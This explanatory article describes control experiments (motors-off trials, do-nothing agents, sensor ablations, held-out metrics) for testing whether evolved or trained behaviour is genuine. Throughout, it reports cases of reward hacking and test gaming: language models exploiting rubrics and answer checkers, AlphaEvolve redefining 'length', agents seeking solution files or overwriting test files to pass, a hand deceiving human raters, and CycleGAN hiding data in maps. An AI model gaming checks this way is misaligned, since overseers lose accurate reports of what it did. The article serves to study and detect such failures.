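# Held-out metrics and control experiments for testing whether evolved or learned behaviour is real

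## How a score can rise without the behaviour

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning both produce behaviour by trial and error. A program tries out ways of controlling something (a simulated animal, a robot, a game character, a language model), scores each attempt, and favours whatever raised the score. Researchers often take a rising score as evidence that the system has learned the task. Held-out metrics and control experiments test that inference, which has proved wrong in simulators, games, laboratory hardware and language models.

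*EC surprising us again* (2026), a blog post of 4 March by Claus Aranha, an evolutionary computation researcher at the University of Tsukuba, describes a student's attempt to evolve soft robots, which are simulated machines with deformable bodies. The student began with a simple task and a standard genetic algorithm, and sent Aranha a graph of the best robot's fitness in each generation. Fitness started low, climbed, and levelled off at a higher value, as it does when such an algorithm works. Aranha knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot, which showed it flying away. The robot had triggered a bug in the physics simulation, so its high fitness was not evidence that it was adapting to its task.

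The graph accurately showed what happened inside the simulator, but a successful experiment could have produced a line of the same shape. Aranha calls the habit behind such results "Kaggle Science", after the website that hosts data-science competitions. Researchers push one measure upwards until a high score obscures a bad result.

Aranha also points to the standard collection of such cases, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). Its organisers asked the field's mailing lists for stories, received 90 submissions and published 32, drawn from the work of more than 50 researchers. Most had circulated only by word of mouth, partly because papers conventionally report the final successful experiment and leave out earlier bugs. About half the cases involve badly chosen fitness functions or faults in software or hardware. The rest are legitimate solutions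 that surprised the people who found them, or results that resemble biology. The collection shows many ways a score can mislead, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens because the organisers picked the cases for their interest. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has since added 26 cases, many from reinforcement learning and language models.

### Scores, curves and runs

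An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates. Each has a digital genome, a list of numbers or instructions that determines features such as a robot's shape and the connections in its controller. A fitness function gives every candidate a score. The program copies the high scorers, makes small random changes to the copies, sometimes mixes two parents, and repeats. Each round is called a generation. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it covers before it falls, so the algorithm breeds from the controllers that travel farthest. Because fitness measures only distance, a controller that covers the same distance without walking gets the same score.

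Reinforcement learning usually improves one agent at a time. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. A learning rule adjusts the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Dharna and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot that gains reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking it. For a language model, the action is a piece of text, and the reward often comes from another program, such as a unit test that runs the model's code or a check that its answer matches a known one.

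A *training objective*, such as fitness or reward, is the number that evolution or learning works to increase. A *training curve* plots this number against generations or training steps. The Tsukuba graph plotted the best individual's score in each generation, while other curves plot an average over many attempts. In both cases, a rising curve shows that optimisation is increasing the objective, but not whether performance on the task is improving. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

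A *held-out metric* measures the intended behaviour, but training does not optimise it and nobody uses it to choose among candidates. Some practitioners call it an honest metric. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports one beside each training curve. The reward includes partial credit for proving parts of a program correct. The experimenters measure it at every step, and every five steps they also measure the share of unseen problems on which the whole proof passes. If the reward rises while this share stays flat, the model is earning more partial credit without completing more proofs. The share would stop being a held-out metric if someone used it to decide which version of the model to publish.

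Both methods rely on random choices, such as mutations or the agent's early actions. A *seed* is the number that starts those choices, and the same method takes a different course with a different seed. A *run* is one complete process of evolution or training from its own starting point. The strength of a claim about a method depends on the number of runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats a training run from one seed as the unit of replication, and the versions of the model saved along the way as repeated measurements of that run. By the same reasoning, a thousand robots from one evolving population, many of them close relatives, count as one run. Seeds can affect results a great deal. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that when ten runs of one algorithm, with identical settings but different seeds, are averaged in two groups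 of five, the two curves can look as if they came from different methods.

A *control run* repeats a test or a training run with one suspected cause of the score removed and everything else unchanged. If the score stays the same, it did not depend on that cause.

### Five causes of a misleading rise

Each cause below calls for its own check.

| Why the score rose | Check |
|---|---|
| The body or the task supplies the score | Score the body with its motors off, or score an agent that does nothing |
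| The simulator is wrong | Replay the same controller under altered or more accurate physics |
| The measure differs from the goal | Record a held-out metric |
| The ability was there before training | Train again on a reward that carries no information about correctness |
| Someone picked the best of many noisy results | Score the winner again on fresh trials, and report every seed |

A score can rise because of gravity or other software rather than the behaviour it is meant to measure. Karl Sims's tall simulated creatures gained speed by falling over. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in which agents learned to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was on course. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area they controlled. The game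 then handed their units back to its fairly competent built-in computer player, which did the fighting. The researchers fixed this by changing how the boundary worked. Comparing the agents with a do-nothing agent would probably not have revealed the problem, because an agent that stands still never reaches the boundary. A comparison with a controller that only walked off the field would have been more informative.

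The robot at Tsukuba flew because of a simulator error, and its case shows why one check cannot replace another. Aranha does not say which part of the physics was at fault. If the bug occurred only when the robot moved, switching off the motors would have ended the flight, and the robot would have wrongly appeared to earn its score by moving.

When the measure differs from the goal, a score can rise without the behaviour even if the physics is correct and the agent is fully active. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. For about 240 steps, the rubric-based score and an independent "gold" score rose together, so the model was improving. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the rubric-based score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the model was worse than it had been at step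 240. The divergence can be sharper when the measure is crude. In *MEND* (2026), training an image generator on an automatic aesthetic score raised that score from 5.2 to 9.7, while the scores from every other evaluator collapsed.

An *exploit* is a way to raise the training objective without doing the intended task. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a model that learned to append the units its answer-checking program required, which produced an apparent gain of 99% but no real improvement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a more inventive exploit, reported by a user of AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite code and an evaluation function scores the result. The user said AlphaEvolve had defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of "length". AlphaEvolve's developers had already added a second model to look for loopholes before each experiment.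 It caught common ones, but exploits still turned up regularly during evolution.

A wrong simulator can't always be separated cleanly from a wrong measure. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments but concede that the categories overlap, because reward and environment together define the task. The distinction is still useful for choosing a check, since improving the simulator's physics will not fix a bad rubric.

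Prior ability is mostly a problem with language models, which are trained on a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins. The score at the start of training gives a first indication of how much a model can already do. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL*, the reward on one set of problems starts well above zero at every model size, because the untrained policy can already complete a good fraction of the proof steps. On another task, repairing the annotations that a proof needs, 3.1% of held-out problems verify at the start and 68.8% do after training. Existing skill is a much less likely explanation for that rise, but a low starting score does not rule it out. A model may be able to do a task but fail because it writes the answer in the wrong form, in which case it may have learned little more than the form during training. A *random-reward control* tests for prior ability more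 directly. If a model improves just as much when the reward does not depend on whether its answers are correct, then the information in the real reward cannot explain the improvement.

The remaining cause is selection, which can raise a score even when the simulator and the measure have no faults. *Selection inflation* is the amount by which a score overstates true performance because someone chose the candidate for having that score. *Autorubric* (2026) scored ten saved versions of a model on the same 81 prompts and reported the highest score, 0.795 at step 25. By step 45 the score had dropped to 0.629. The paper acknowledges that nobody fixed the stopping rule in advance and that scores on the prompts used to choose the winner do not independently confirm its performance. Some of the 0.795 may be selection inflation, and measuring how much would require fresh prompts.

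### What counts as real

A learned or evolved behaviour is real if the score depends on the claimed behaviour and persists when other causes of the score are removed, and if the result recurs across runs. The last condition concerns the method more than the individual. If only one run in ten produces a robot that walks, that robot's walking is still real, but the claim that the method produces walking robots fails.

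Whether behaviour is "real" depends on the claim being tested, so an exploit can be real behaviour without being the behaviour claimed. A well-known example, retold by Dharna and colleagues, comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent trained on the in-game score found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. This is a fairly precise skill. It depends on the agent's actions and on no known error in the game's physics, and there is no obvious reason why it should not recur with other seeds. The agent has learned to score points in CoastRunners but not to race, and only a measure such as whether the boat finishes the course can distinguish the two.

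Recurrence across runs is on its own weak evidence for the intended behaviour, because an easy exploit may turn up in every run, and more reliably than the behaviour the designers wanted. A solution that looks strange may still be legitimate, and Lehman and colleagues devote a whole category to such cases, so strangeness is only weak evidence against the intended behaviour. It helps to write down the claim before choosing the checks.

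### Watching the behaviour

Visual inspection is the easiest check and often the first to find a problem. Its main advantage is that it needs no hypothesis. A control run removes a cause that somebody has already thought of, whereas anyone who sees a ground robot leave the ground knows at once that something is wrong. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to "regularly visualize" their simulated solutions, and Foerster's team discovered by watching its agents that they were leaving the battlefield.

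Behaviour can also be inspected with instruments other than video. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real electronic circuit as an oscillator, which should produce a steady wave. One circuit earned a near-perfect fitness score, but an oscilloscope showed its output fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio, amplifying signals from nearby computers, and those signals held steady for the two milliseconds over which the fitness function sampled them.

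People watching the behaviour can also be wrong. In another case from *AI Finds A Way*, people compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object, and the agent learned from their choices. It learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth. Because the agent was trained on the viewers' judgements, watching the same clips again from the same angle could hardly have served as an independent check.

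Aranha cautions that although virtual robots are easy to visualise, the same failure could occur in "more complex and opaque" problems. One example is CycleGAN, a program that translates images from one style to another. It was trained to turn an aerial photograph into a map and then recover the photograph from the map. The recovered photographs were very good, even though a map has no room for that much detail. Casey Chu and colleagues found that the program was hiding the detail in the map as a faint high-frequency pattern. It perfectly recovered a row of black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey, so inspecting the map by eye would not have revealed the problem.

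Evolution can also produce far more candidates than anyone will watch, and a video of the best one doesn't show the rest of the population or any other run. Researchers who work with language-model agents have begun to use other models to review agents' behaviour. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which sets agents to repair faulty computer systems, uses GPT-6 Astra to read the records afterwards and give each a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 or more marks undesirable conduct, such as looking for the solution files. At 0.85 or more, the record typically shows a strategy for passing the checks without making the intended repair, such as a temporary recovery in place of a lasting fix. People also review some of the tasks. This screening covers every record, which no human viewer could do, but it is limited to the conduct its rubric describes, and an agent whose record reads like ordinary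 work will get a low score whatever it did.

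## Scoring a body with its motors off and an agent that does nothing

Watching a body move does not always show whether its motors moved it, because gravity can move it too. A tall body that starts a trial upright has potential energy, which turns into motion when it falls. Karl Sims ran into this problem in work published in 1994, in which he evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. A small neural network set the torque, or turning force, at each joint, and evolution altered the blocks and the network together. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims measured walking as average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like crawling, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they moved by falling over. Some added a somersault, which kept them moving a little longer.

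A *motors-off control* is a second trial of the same body with its actuators (the motors or artificial muscles that move it) turned off. A creature that merely topples should score about the same in both trials, while one that walks should lose most of its score.

### Running the control

1. Rebuild the individual from its saved genome, so that it has the same shape, mass and joints.
2. Put it in the same starting pose, on the same ground, with the same physics settings. If the trial has random elements, reuse their seed.
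3. Disable the actuators. Let the controller go on computing, but cut the link between its commands and the body, so that nothing else in the program changes.
4. Run the trial for the same length of time, including any settling period, and score it with the same code.
5. Report the score with motors on, the score with motors off, and the difference between them.

The motors-off test is worth running on every evolved individual, not only the champion. One champion that scores by falling may be a fluke, but if motors-off scores climb from generation to generation, the population is evolving better ways to fall. Plotting both motors-on and motors-off scores on the training curve shows this early.

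Motors-off trials add a moderate amount of computing time. Chaumont and Adami (2011), in *Evolution of Sustained Foraging in 3D Environments With Physics*, evolved simulated animals that walk to food, using populations of 200 and typically 40 to 50 generations. Scoring one animal took about five seconds, so scoring 200 animals in each of 40 generations takes about 11 hours on one processor. A motors-off trial for each animal would at most double that. An experimenter without that much computing time can test only the best individual in each generation, which takes a few minutes in total but gives less information about the rest of the population.

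The motors-off score should stay out of the fitness function. If an experimenter subtracts it from fitness, evolution can raise fitness by lowering the motors-off score, for instance with a body that stands still until a slight push topples it.

### Three meanings of "off"

"Motors off" can mean at least three things, and they can give different scores for the same body.

| Setting | What the body does | What stays in place |
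|---|---|---|
| Zero torque | The joints swing freely and the body collapses like a puppet without strings | Shape and mass of the parts, joint limits, friction |
| Joints locked | The body acts as one rigid piece, which either stands or topples like a post | The starting posture |
| Actuators at rest length | The muscles or servos resist stretching, so the body roughly keeps its built shape but can sag and bounce | Posture and springiness |

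A two-metre tower of three blocks, hinged end to end, might have an evolved controller that only keeps the hinges stiff. The tower tips over, and its centre of gravity lands about a metre to one side. With the joints locked it falls the same way, so the difference between the evolved and control distances is zero. With zero torque it collapses in a heap near its base, after moving perhaps 0.3 m. The difference is then 0.7 m, and the motors appear to produce most of the movement, although they only held the tower straight while it fell. Sims's creatures were tall and rigid, so locking their joints would probably have been the more revealing test.

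Zero torque can also give a higher motors-off score than locked joints. A four-legged body with bent knees and a heavy front may stand still when its joints lock but pitch forward when they go limp. It then scores zero with locked joints and above zero with limp ones, even though the collapse never happens in the real trial.

The right motors-off setting depends on the claim being tested. Locking the joints suits the claim that the body moves itself by moving its joints, because it removes that movement and keeps the posture. Zero torque is a fairer test of whether the controller contributes anything, including holding the body up. Rest length suits soft robots, whose muscles have a natural length but no joints to lock. A servo holding its rest position still resists disturbances, so this setting differs from having no power. A constant command that holds some other pose is closer to a restricted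 controller than to switching the motors off. Cutting the power on a physical robot usually leaves its joints somewhere between limp and locked, because the gears resist turning.

When two settings are possible, reporting both takes one more trial. A large difference between the two scores shows that posture affects them.

### Jumpers that did not jump

Peter Krcah built on Sims's work, using different simulation software, and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. The first fitness function was the maximum height of the creature's centre of gravity during the test. Lehman and colleagues report that this produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, and occasionally a tall tower that scored well without moving.

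Rough arithmetic shows why the tower did well. Suppose each body's centre of gravity is halfway up. The 15 cm jumper starts at 7.5 cm and rises to 14.5 cm, while a 30 cm tower scores 15 cm by standing still. With the motors off, the jumper's score drops to 7.5 cm while the tower's stays at 15 cm, so the control distinguishes them. It doesn't matter here what "off" means, because the score is the maximum height over the whole test, including the first instant. Even a limp tower that collapses immediately keeps its 15 cm.

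Krcah then changed the fitness measure to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start. A static tower now scored nothing, since its lowest block stayed on the floor. Some of the new winners were extremely tall, and their jumps scored nearly ten times higher than before. Krcah watched them and found that they were somersaulting. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air.

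A motors-off control only partly catches this creature. If the head balances on the pole without the kick, the foot never leaves the ground and the motors-off score is close to zero, so subtracting it leaves nearly the whole score, as it would for a true jumper. If the body is unstable, it tips over anyway and the foot may rise a little, so the motors-off score may be above zero. Both results are correct in that there is no somersault without the kick, but the height comes mainly from the length of the pole. A better measure is how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting point. On that measure the true jumper gains 7 cm, the tower gains nothing, and the somersaulter gains little because its heavy head goes down as its foot goes up.

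### Removing the fall before the clock starts

Sims dealt with the falling creatures by giving each one time to settle at the start of its simulation and counting only later movement towards fitness. Unlike a control run afterwards, this changes what evolution favours. It adds only a short stretch of simulation to each trial.

Letting a body settle before scoring doesn't work if the body can balance. A stiff tower that stays upright through the settling period keeps its potential energy, and a small push from a motor can release it once scoring starts. The motors-off control doesn't detect this either, because the tower scores zero without a push.

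Chaumont and Adami used a more active version, in which the simulator placed each animal above the ground and repeatedly activated and deactivated it before starting the timer. This presumably also toppled bodies that would have stood through a quiet wait. The aim was to exclude any body that covered some distance by falling, "without using its brain at all". They add that such bodies hold back the evolution of efficient gaits, because they arise by chance far more easily than coordinated, repeating movements do. This is a strong reason to deal with falling during evolution as well as testing for it afterwards, since a control at the end may show only that the run used its generations to evolve falling.

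Their fitness formula also favoured steady movement, but too weakly to do the job alone. In its basic form, the score for approaching one piece of food is a product over time steps,

W = (1 + Δd₁)(1 + Δd₂)(1 + Δd₃)…,

where each Δd is the distance in metres by which the animal came closer during one fiftieth of a second. For a given total distance and number of steps, the product is largest when all the gains are equal. Now suppose one body falls 3 m towards the food in the first second of a ten-second trial and then lies still. Its score is 1.06 multiplied by itself 50 times, about 18.4. A body that walks the same 3 m at an even pace over the full ten seconds gets 1.006 multiplied by itself 500 times, about 19.9. The walker's advantage is only 8%. The formula also gives a body that never moves a score of 1, not 0, so an experimenter should run the motors-off trial instead of assuming what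 it would show.

Chaumont and Adami took another such precaution in the foraging study. When they later mapped where each animal could find food, they left out every position within four metres of the start. An animal absorbed a piece of food once the centre of its main block came within two metres of it, so it could have collected some of the excluded food without moving, and the map would have shown this as foraging.

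### Checking the wiring

Some bodies can be ruled out before any trial. To save computing time, Chaumont and Adami discarded animals that had no chance of moving or sensing, which were those with only one block or with a neural network not connected to the motors, the sensors, or both. They also discarded bodies whose parts overlapped at the first time step, because these were likely to make the physics unstable.

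A connection check inspects the wiring diagram and ignores the score, so a body can't pass just by falling a long way. If no path leads from the network to a motor, the controller contributed nothing to the distance the body covered. But a connection need not do anything useful. The network may send the motors a constant signal, or one too weak to move them. Sensors can also be connected but unused. In the same study, when Chaumont and Adami put all the food roughly in front of the animals, almost every animal evolved its own fixed path forwards and collected some reward from each piece without using its sensors, even though it had passed the connection check.

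The check also has to suit the task. Finding food in different directions requires sensing, so discarding a body without working sensors is reasonable. In a study of walking on flat ground, the same rule could discard a good walker, because a network unit that generates waves by itself can drive legs without sensor input. The networks in the foraging study included such units.

### The same pair over a longer trial

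In an invented example, a creature covers 3.0 m in ten seconds with its motors on and 2.6 m with them off. At least three quite different creatures could produce these results, so they don't establish that falling supplied 87% of the distance and the motors 13%. Running both trials for 20 seconds distinguishes the three.

| What the creature does with its motors on | On, 10 s | Off, 10 s | On, 20 s | Off, 20 s |
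|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, with a push that adds 0.4 m | 3.0 m | 2.6 m | 3.0 m | 2.6 m |
| Falls, and crawls 0.4 m in every ten seconds | 3.0 m | 2.6 m | 3.4 m | 2.6 m |
| Stays upright and walks at 0.3 m per second | 3.0 m | 2.6 m | 6.0 m | 2.6 m |

A body on flat ground with ordinary friction can fall only once, so the distance it covers by falling stops growing after a second or two, while walking distance keeps growing for as long as the trial lasts. None of the last creature's 3.0 m comes from falling. Its motors hold it up as well as move it forwards, and when they are switched off it collapses and happens to cover 2.6 m as it falls.

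Subtracting the motors-off score from the motors-on score gives the motors' share only if the body falls the same way in both trials and the motors just add to that fall. Active control often works against a fall, so the difference can be negative. For example, a body might walk 2.0 m with its motors on and topple 2.6 m with them off. A small or negative difference is a reason to investigate further, but it isn't conclusive.

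The distance covered between the tenth and twentieth seconds is more informative. It is 0 m for the first creature, 0.4 m for the second and 3.0 m for the third. A longer trial also weakens the incentive to fall if fitness is an average speed, as it was for Sims. The 2.6 m fall adds 0.26 m per second to the average speed over ten seconds and 0.13 m per second over 20.

The longer trial also has weaknesses. Evolution selected these creatures only for what they do in the first ten seconds, so a real gait may break down soon after, and a lack of progress in the second half does not prove that the first half was a fall. Steady progress does not prove walking either, because a round body on a slope can roll for as long as the slope lasts.

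### What passes and what fails wrongly

A good gait can score well above zero with the motors off. Engineers have built two-legged machines with no motors that walk down a gentle slope, each leg swinging forward like a pendulum. An efficient walker on level ground may use the same effect and add only a little energy at each step. On a slope, such a walker would keep much of its score with its motors off. That result would be a serious objection to a claim about its controller, but it would support a claim that its body has an efficient shape. As with the boat that scored points without racing, the experimenter has to state the claim before interpreting the score.

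The opposite error, passing an exploit that needs the motors, is more dangerous because it looks like success. The flying robot at Tsukuba might have passed this way. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts to gain speed from errors in the simulated physics, and a motors-off control would have passed them. The same error can occur without faulty physics. Some of Chaumont and Adami's animals flung themselves into the air with violent motor impulses, hopped at random and sometimes landed on or near food. Switching off the motors would have shown only that they used their motors to jump. Chaumont and Adami found that an unusually fit individual, especially early in evolution, was usually a sign of a bad strategy.

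A high motors-off score can come from gravity, which is the usual explanation, or from a simulator error that pushes a limp body along the ground. The score alone can't distinguish the two, so the recording of the motors-off trial is worth watching too.

### Software that scores by doing nothing

A program can also score well by doing nothing. Lehman and colleagues describe tests at MIT Lincoln Labs of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. One task was to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. Scoring a program that returns an empty list before running GenProg would have revealed this flaw in the test. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program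 could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

The *do-nothing agent* applies this check to language-model agents. It takes no action or submits an empty answer, and the benchmark scores it as it would any other agent. The best-known result comes from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can look up and change records in a database. After the conversation, the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, also searches the agent's replies for required text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, resolved 35% of the airline tasks.

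The passes come from requests that the agent should refuse. For example, a customer may ask to cancel a flight and get a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds the rule and declines, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and these tasks require no particular text in the reply. τ-bench can also require success in every one of several attempts, which exposes unreliable agents but not one that never acts, because it gets the same result each time.

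Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that output all the data it had. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. The extra passes came from tasks in which the benchmark only searched for a string that the data happened to contain. Testing with an agent that does nothing could not have revealed this fault.

Such faults are easy to find, but few benchmark developers have published checks for them. Zhu and colleagues include scores for trivial agents in their checklist of good practice, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed reported none. The exception was GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, which reported results for a search engine.

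In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded τ-bench conversations through the benchmark's scoring code. The code gave zero when they corrupted a database entry or altered a required answer, so it did detect real mistakes. Yet an empty record of actions still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%), because those tasks required no database change and no output. It is unclear why this is lower than the earlier 6.0%, though the two teams may have used different versions of the tasks.

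A software agent can also do nothing in several ways. Zhang and colleagues examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. Its original scoring program checked the form of a submission and its log but never compared the records with the true ones. An empty data file scored 0.648 out of 1 if the submission and log were in the right form, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues made the language models do all the work themselves, GPT-4o-mini submitted nothing on one task and scored zero, while Llama 3.3 70B submitted files with no correct records and scored 0.523. Testing only an agent that quits would have made ComtradeBench look sound, so it is worth testing no submission, an empty answer and a correctly formatted empty file separately.

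ComtradeBench's standard set-up was a closer counterpart to the falling body, because the software around the model supplied nearly all of the score. It retried failed requests, removed duplicate records, fetched every page and submitted the result. Two leading models each averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. Replacing the model with the script reveals the software's contribution, but a truly idle agent might not if the software waits for the model to start the job.

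*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), an audit, reports the most extreme case, in which an empty submission received full marks on a task from WildClawBench, a collection of long practical jobs for agents. The scoring was faulty, so the agent needed no trick. When the auditors rescored the submission with a validity check, the score fell by 1.00, the whole range. The case shows how large the error can be but not how common it is, because it came from 105 WildClawBench runs that the auditors had picked for looking suspicious. Only six of those runs had a fault that affected the score.

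The do-nothing agent, like the motors-off control, misses exploits that require action, as it probably would have in the StarCraft II battles. Zhu and colleagues found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without completing any jobs.

### Whether the faults have gone

The record of repairs to τ-bench is incomplete. The project notes for its successor, *tau2 bench*, list more than 75 fixes to airline, retail and banking tasks, including removing wrong expected actions, clarifying instructions, correcting impossible constraints and adding missing fallback behaviour. The notes do not list passing by doing nothing as a fault. Some of the fixes may have removed such passes by accident, and a task that rightly ends in a refusal would not look broken to someone checking its answer key.

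Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks describes a cleaned set that keeps 26 of the original 50. The reasons for dropping the others include wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, ambiguous descriptions and dates already in the past, but not that a task can be passed by doing nothing. The do-nothing agent's 38% is 19 of the original 50 tasks. If all 19 were among the 24 that Princeton dropped, its score on the cleaned set would be zero. If none were, it would be 19 out of 26, or 73%. Cleaning a benchmark for other reasons can therefore make this fault worse. Running the do-nothing agent on the cleaned set would show whether it did, and takes almost no time.

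The 2026 probe still found five of the original retail tasks that an empty record passes. Shao and colleagues corrected the WildClawBench score for their own comparison, which shows that a repair is possible but not that the benchmark's maintainers have made one.

### Re-scoring instead of subtracting

Subtracting the do-nothing agent's total from everyone's score to repair a benchmark assumes that every agent collected the free passes and that none of them earned those passes by doing the work. This repeats the mistake of treating the motors-off difference as the motors' share.

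Suppose an invented benchmark has 100 customer requests, of which the agent should carry out 60 and refuse 40. As in τ-bench, a refusal counts as correct if the database stays unchanged, so an agent that does nothing scores 40. In the re-scored version, the agent passes a refusal task only if it looked up the relevant record and gave the customer the correct reason.

| Agent | Requests carried out (of 60) | Refusal tasks passed (of 40) | Original score | Score minus 40 | Refusals with look-up and reason | Re-scored total |
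|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 12 | 38 | 50 | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| B | 15 | 35 | 50 | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| C | 34 | 4 | 38 | −2 | 4 | 38 |

Agents A and B have the same original score, and both score 10 after subtraction, but A mostly gave up without answering, while B found the rule and explained it 35 times. Agent C scores below zero, so it appears worse than no agent, although it carried out more requests than A and B combined. Its weakness is that it grants refunds it should refuse. Only the re-scored totals both separate the three agents and give the idle agent zero.

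Deleting the 40 refusal tasks would also reduce the idle agent's score to zero, but it would discard the only evidence about refusals. C would then lead with 34 out of 60, and the score would not reflect that it gives away the company's money. The refusal tasks test something useful, but the benchmark scores them badly.

The new rule also needs testing against trivial agents. An agent that answers every request with "this ticket is non-refundable" would pass many of the refusal tasks if the benchmark checked only the reply. Requiring the look-up as well would make that agent fail, but not one that opens every record and then refuses every request. It would still fail all 60 of the requests it should carry out, so reporting the two groups of tasks separately would expose it.

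## Removing feedback, senses or learning one at a time

An agent that stops scoring when its motors are turned off is moving itself, but it may not be using its senses to do so. Experimenters usually also claim that an agent sees its surroundings, reacts to events, learns during its life or recognises objects, and each of these claims needs its own control.

| Claim | What to change | Result that supports the claim | Main confound |
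|---|---|---|---|
| It sees | Blank the sensor readings or shuffle them | The score falls | The controller never met such readings in training |
| It reacts | Replay motor commands from an earlier trial after a small disturbance | The replay fails and the live controller succeeds | Replays can fail without any disturbance |
| It learns | Freeze the connections that change during life | The score falls | Changing connections may only keep a rhythm, and fixed ones can still carry memory |
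| It recognises | Present the same items in a random order | The score holds | The new order may contain another pattern |

### Food, poison, food, poison

Lehman and colleagues recount an early version of an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, who were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. An agent met objects one at a time and chose whether to eat each one, with a reward for food and a punishment for poison. Every generation, the experimenters randomly changed which objects were poisonous, so agents could not inherit the answers and would have to learn them by tasting. High-scoring networks evolved, but they had almost no connections or internal neurons, and they ignored most of their sensory input.

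The objects always alternated between food and poison, and the networks had learned to base each choice on the reverse of their most recent reward. One such rule is "eat, unless the last item brought a reward". The agent eats a food, gets a reward, skips the poison, gets nothing, and eats the next food. If the series starts with poison, the agent makes one mistake and then chooses correctly. Changing which objects were poisonous couldn't reveal this, because the rule doesn't use any knowledge of the objects.

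*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the corrected experiment in enough detail to work out what each control would show. There are four summer items and four winter items, and half of each set is poisonous. A network meets all four of the season's items every day. Seasons last five days and a life lasts three years, which makes 120 decisions. Eight inputs identify the item, two carry reward and punishment, and one output determines whether the network eats. A network that eats everything or nothing scores 50%.

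The table compares the alternating rule with an ideal learner, which eats each item once to find out what it is and never forgets.

| Test | Alternating rule | Ideal learner |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation, starting with food | 100% | 97% |
| Strict alternation, item inputs blank | 100% | About 50% |
| Random order within each day | 54% | 97% |

The learner has to taste four poisons in its life, so under strict alternation it scores slightly less than an agent that exploits the order without learning which items are food. Selection therefore favoured the exploit. Either randomising the order or blanking the inputs that identify the items reveals this exploit.

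Freezing the connections might have wrongly suggested that the early networks had learned the foods. The published networks are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass from input to output without loops, so a network has few ways to store its last reward except by changing its connections. If the early networks had the same design, freezing their connections would probably have stopped the alternation and lowered the score.

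The experimenters fixed the problem by randomising the order. In 100 runs of each version of the published experiment, the best networks had a median score of 0.94 when evolution penalised connections and 0.78 when it did not, both far above the alternating rule's 54%. The random order still has a weaker pattern, because every day contains exactly two foods. An agent that eats until it has found two foods and then stops for the day gets 67% of decisions right without recognising anything, so 67% is a fairer baseline than 50% for a claim of recognition. A separate coin toss for each item, to decide whether it is food or poison, would remove the pattern.

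### Blank and shuffled senses

To test whether an agent uses a sensor, an experimenter can set the sensor to zero, replace a camera image with black, or feed in readings from other moments. These shuffled readings keep their usual range of values but no longer match what is happening. If the score falls, the agent may have been using the sensor to do the task, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted the controller.

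A policy can be sensitive to a sensor reading that its task does not require. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) found this on five standard simulated bodies in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*. They corrupted one sensor by adding noise, fixing it at zero or fixing it at a large constant value, and policies trained with SAC, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, quickly got worse. When they trained SAC again with noise on that sensor throughout, the new policy learned to disregard the sensor and still performed well.

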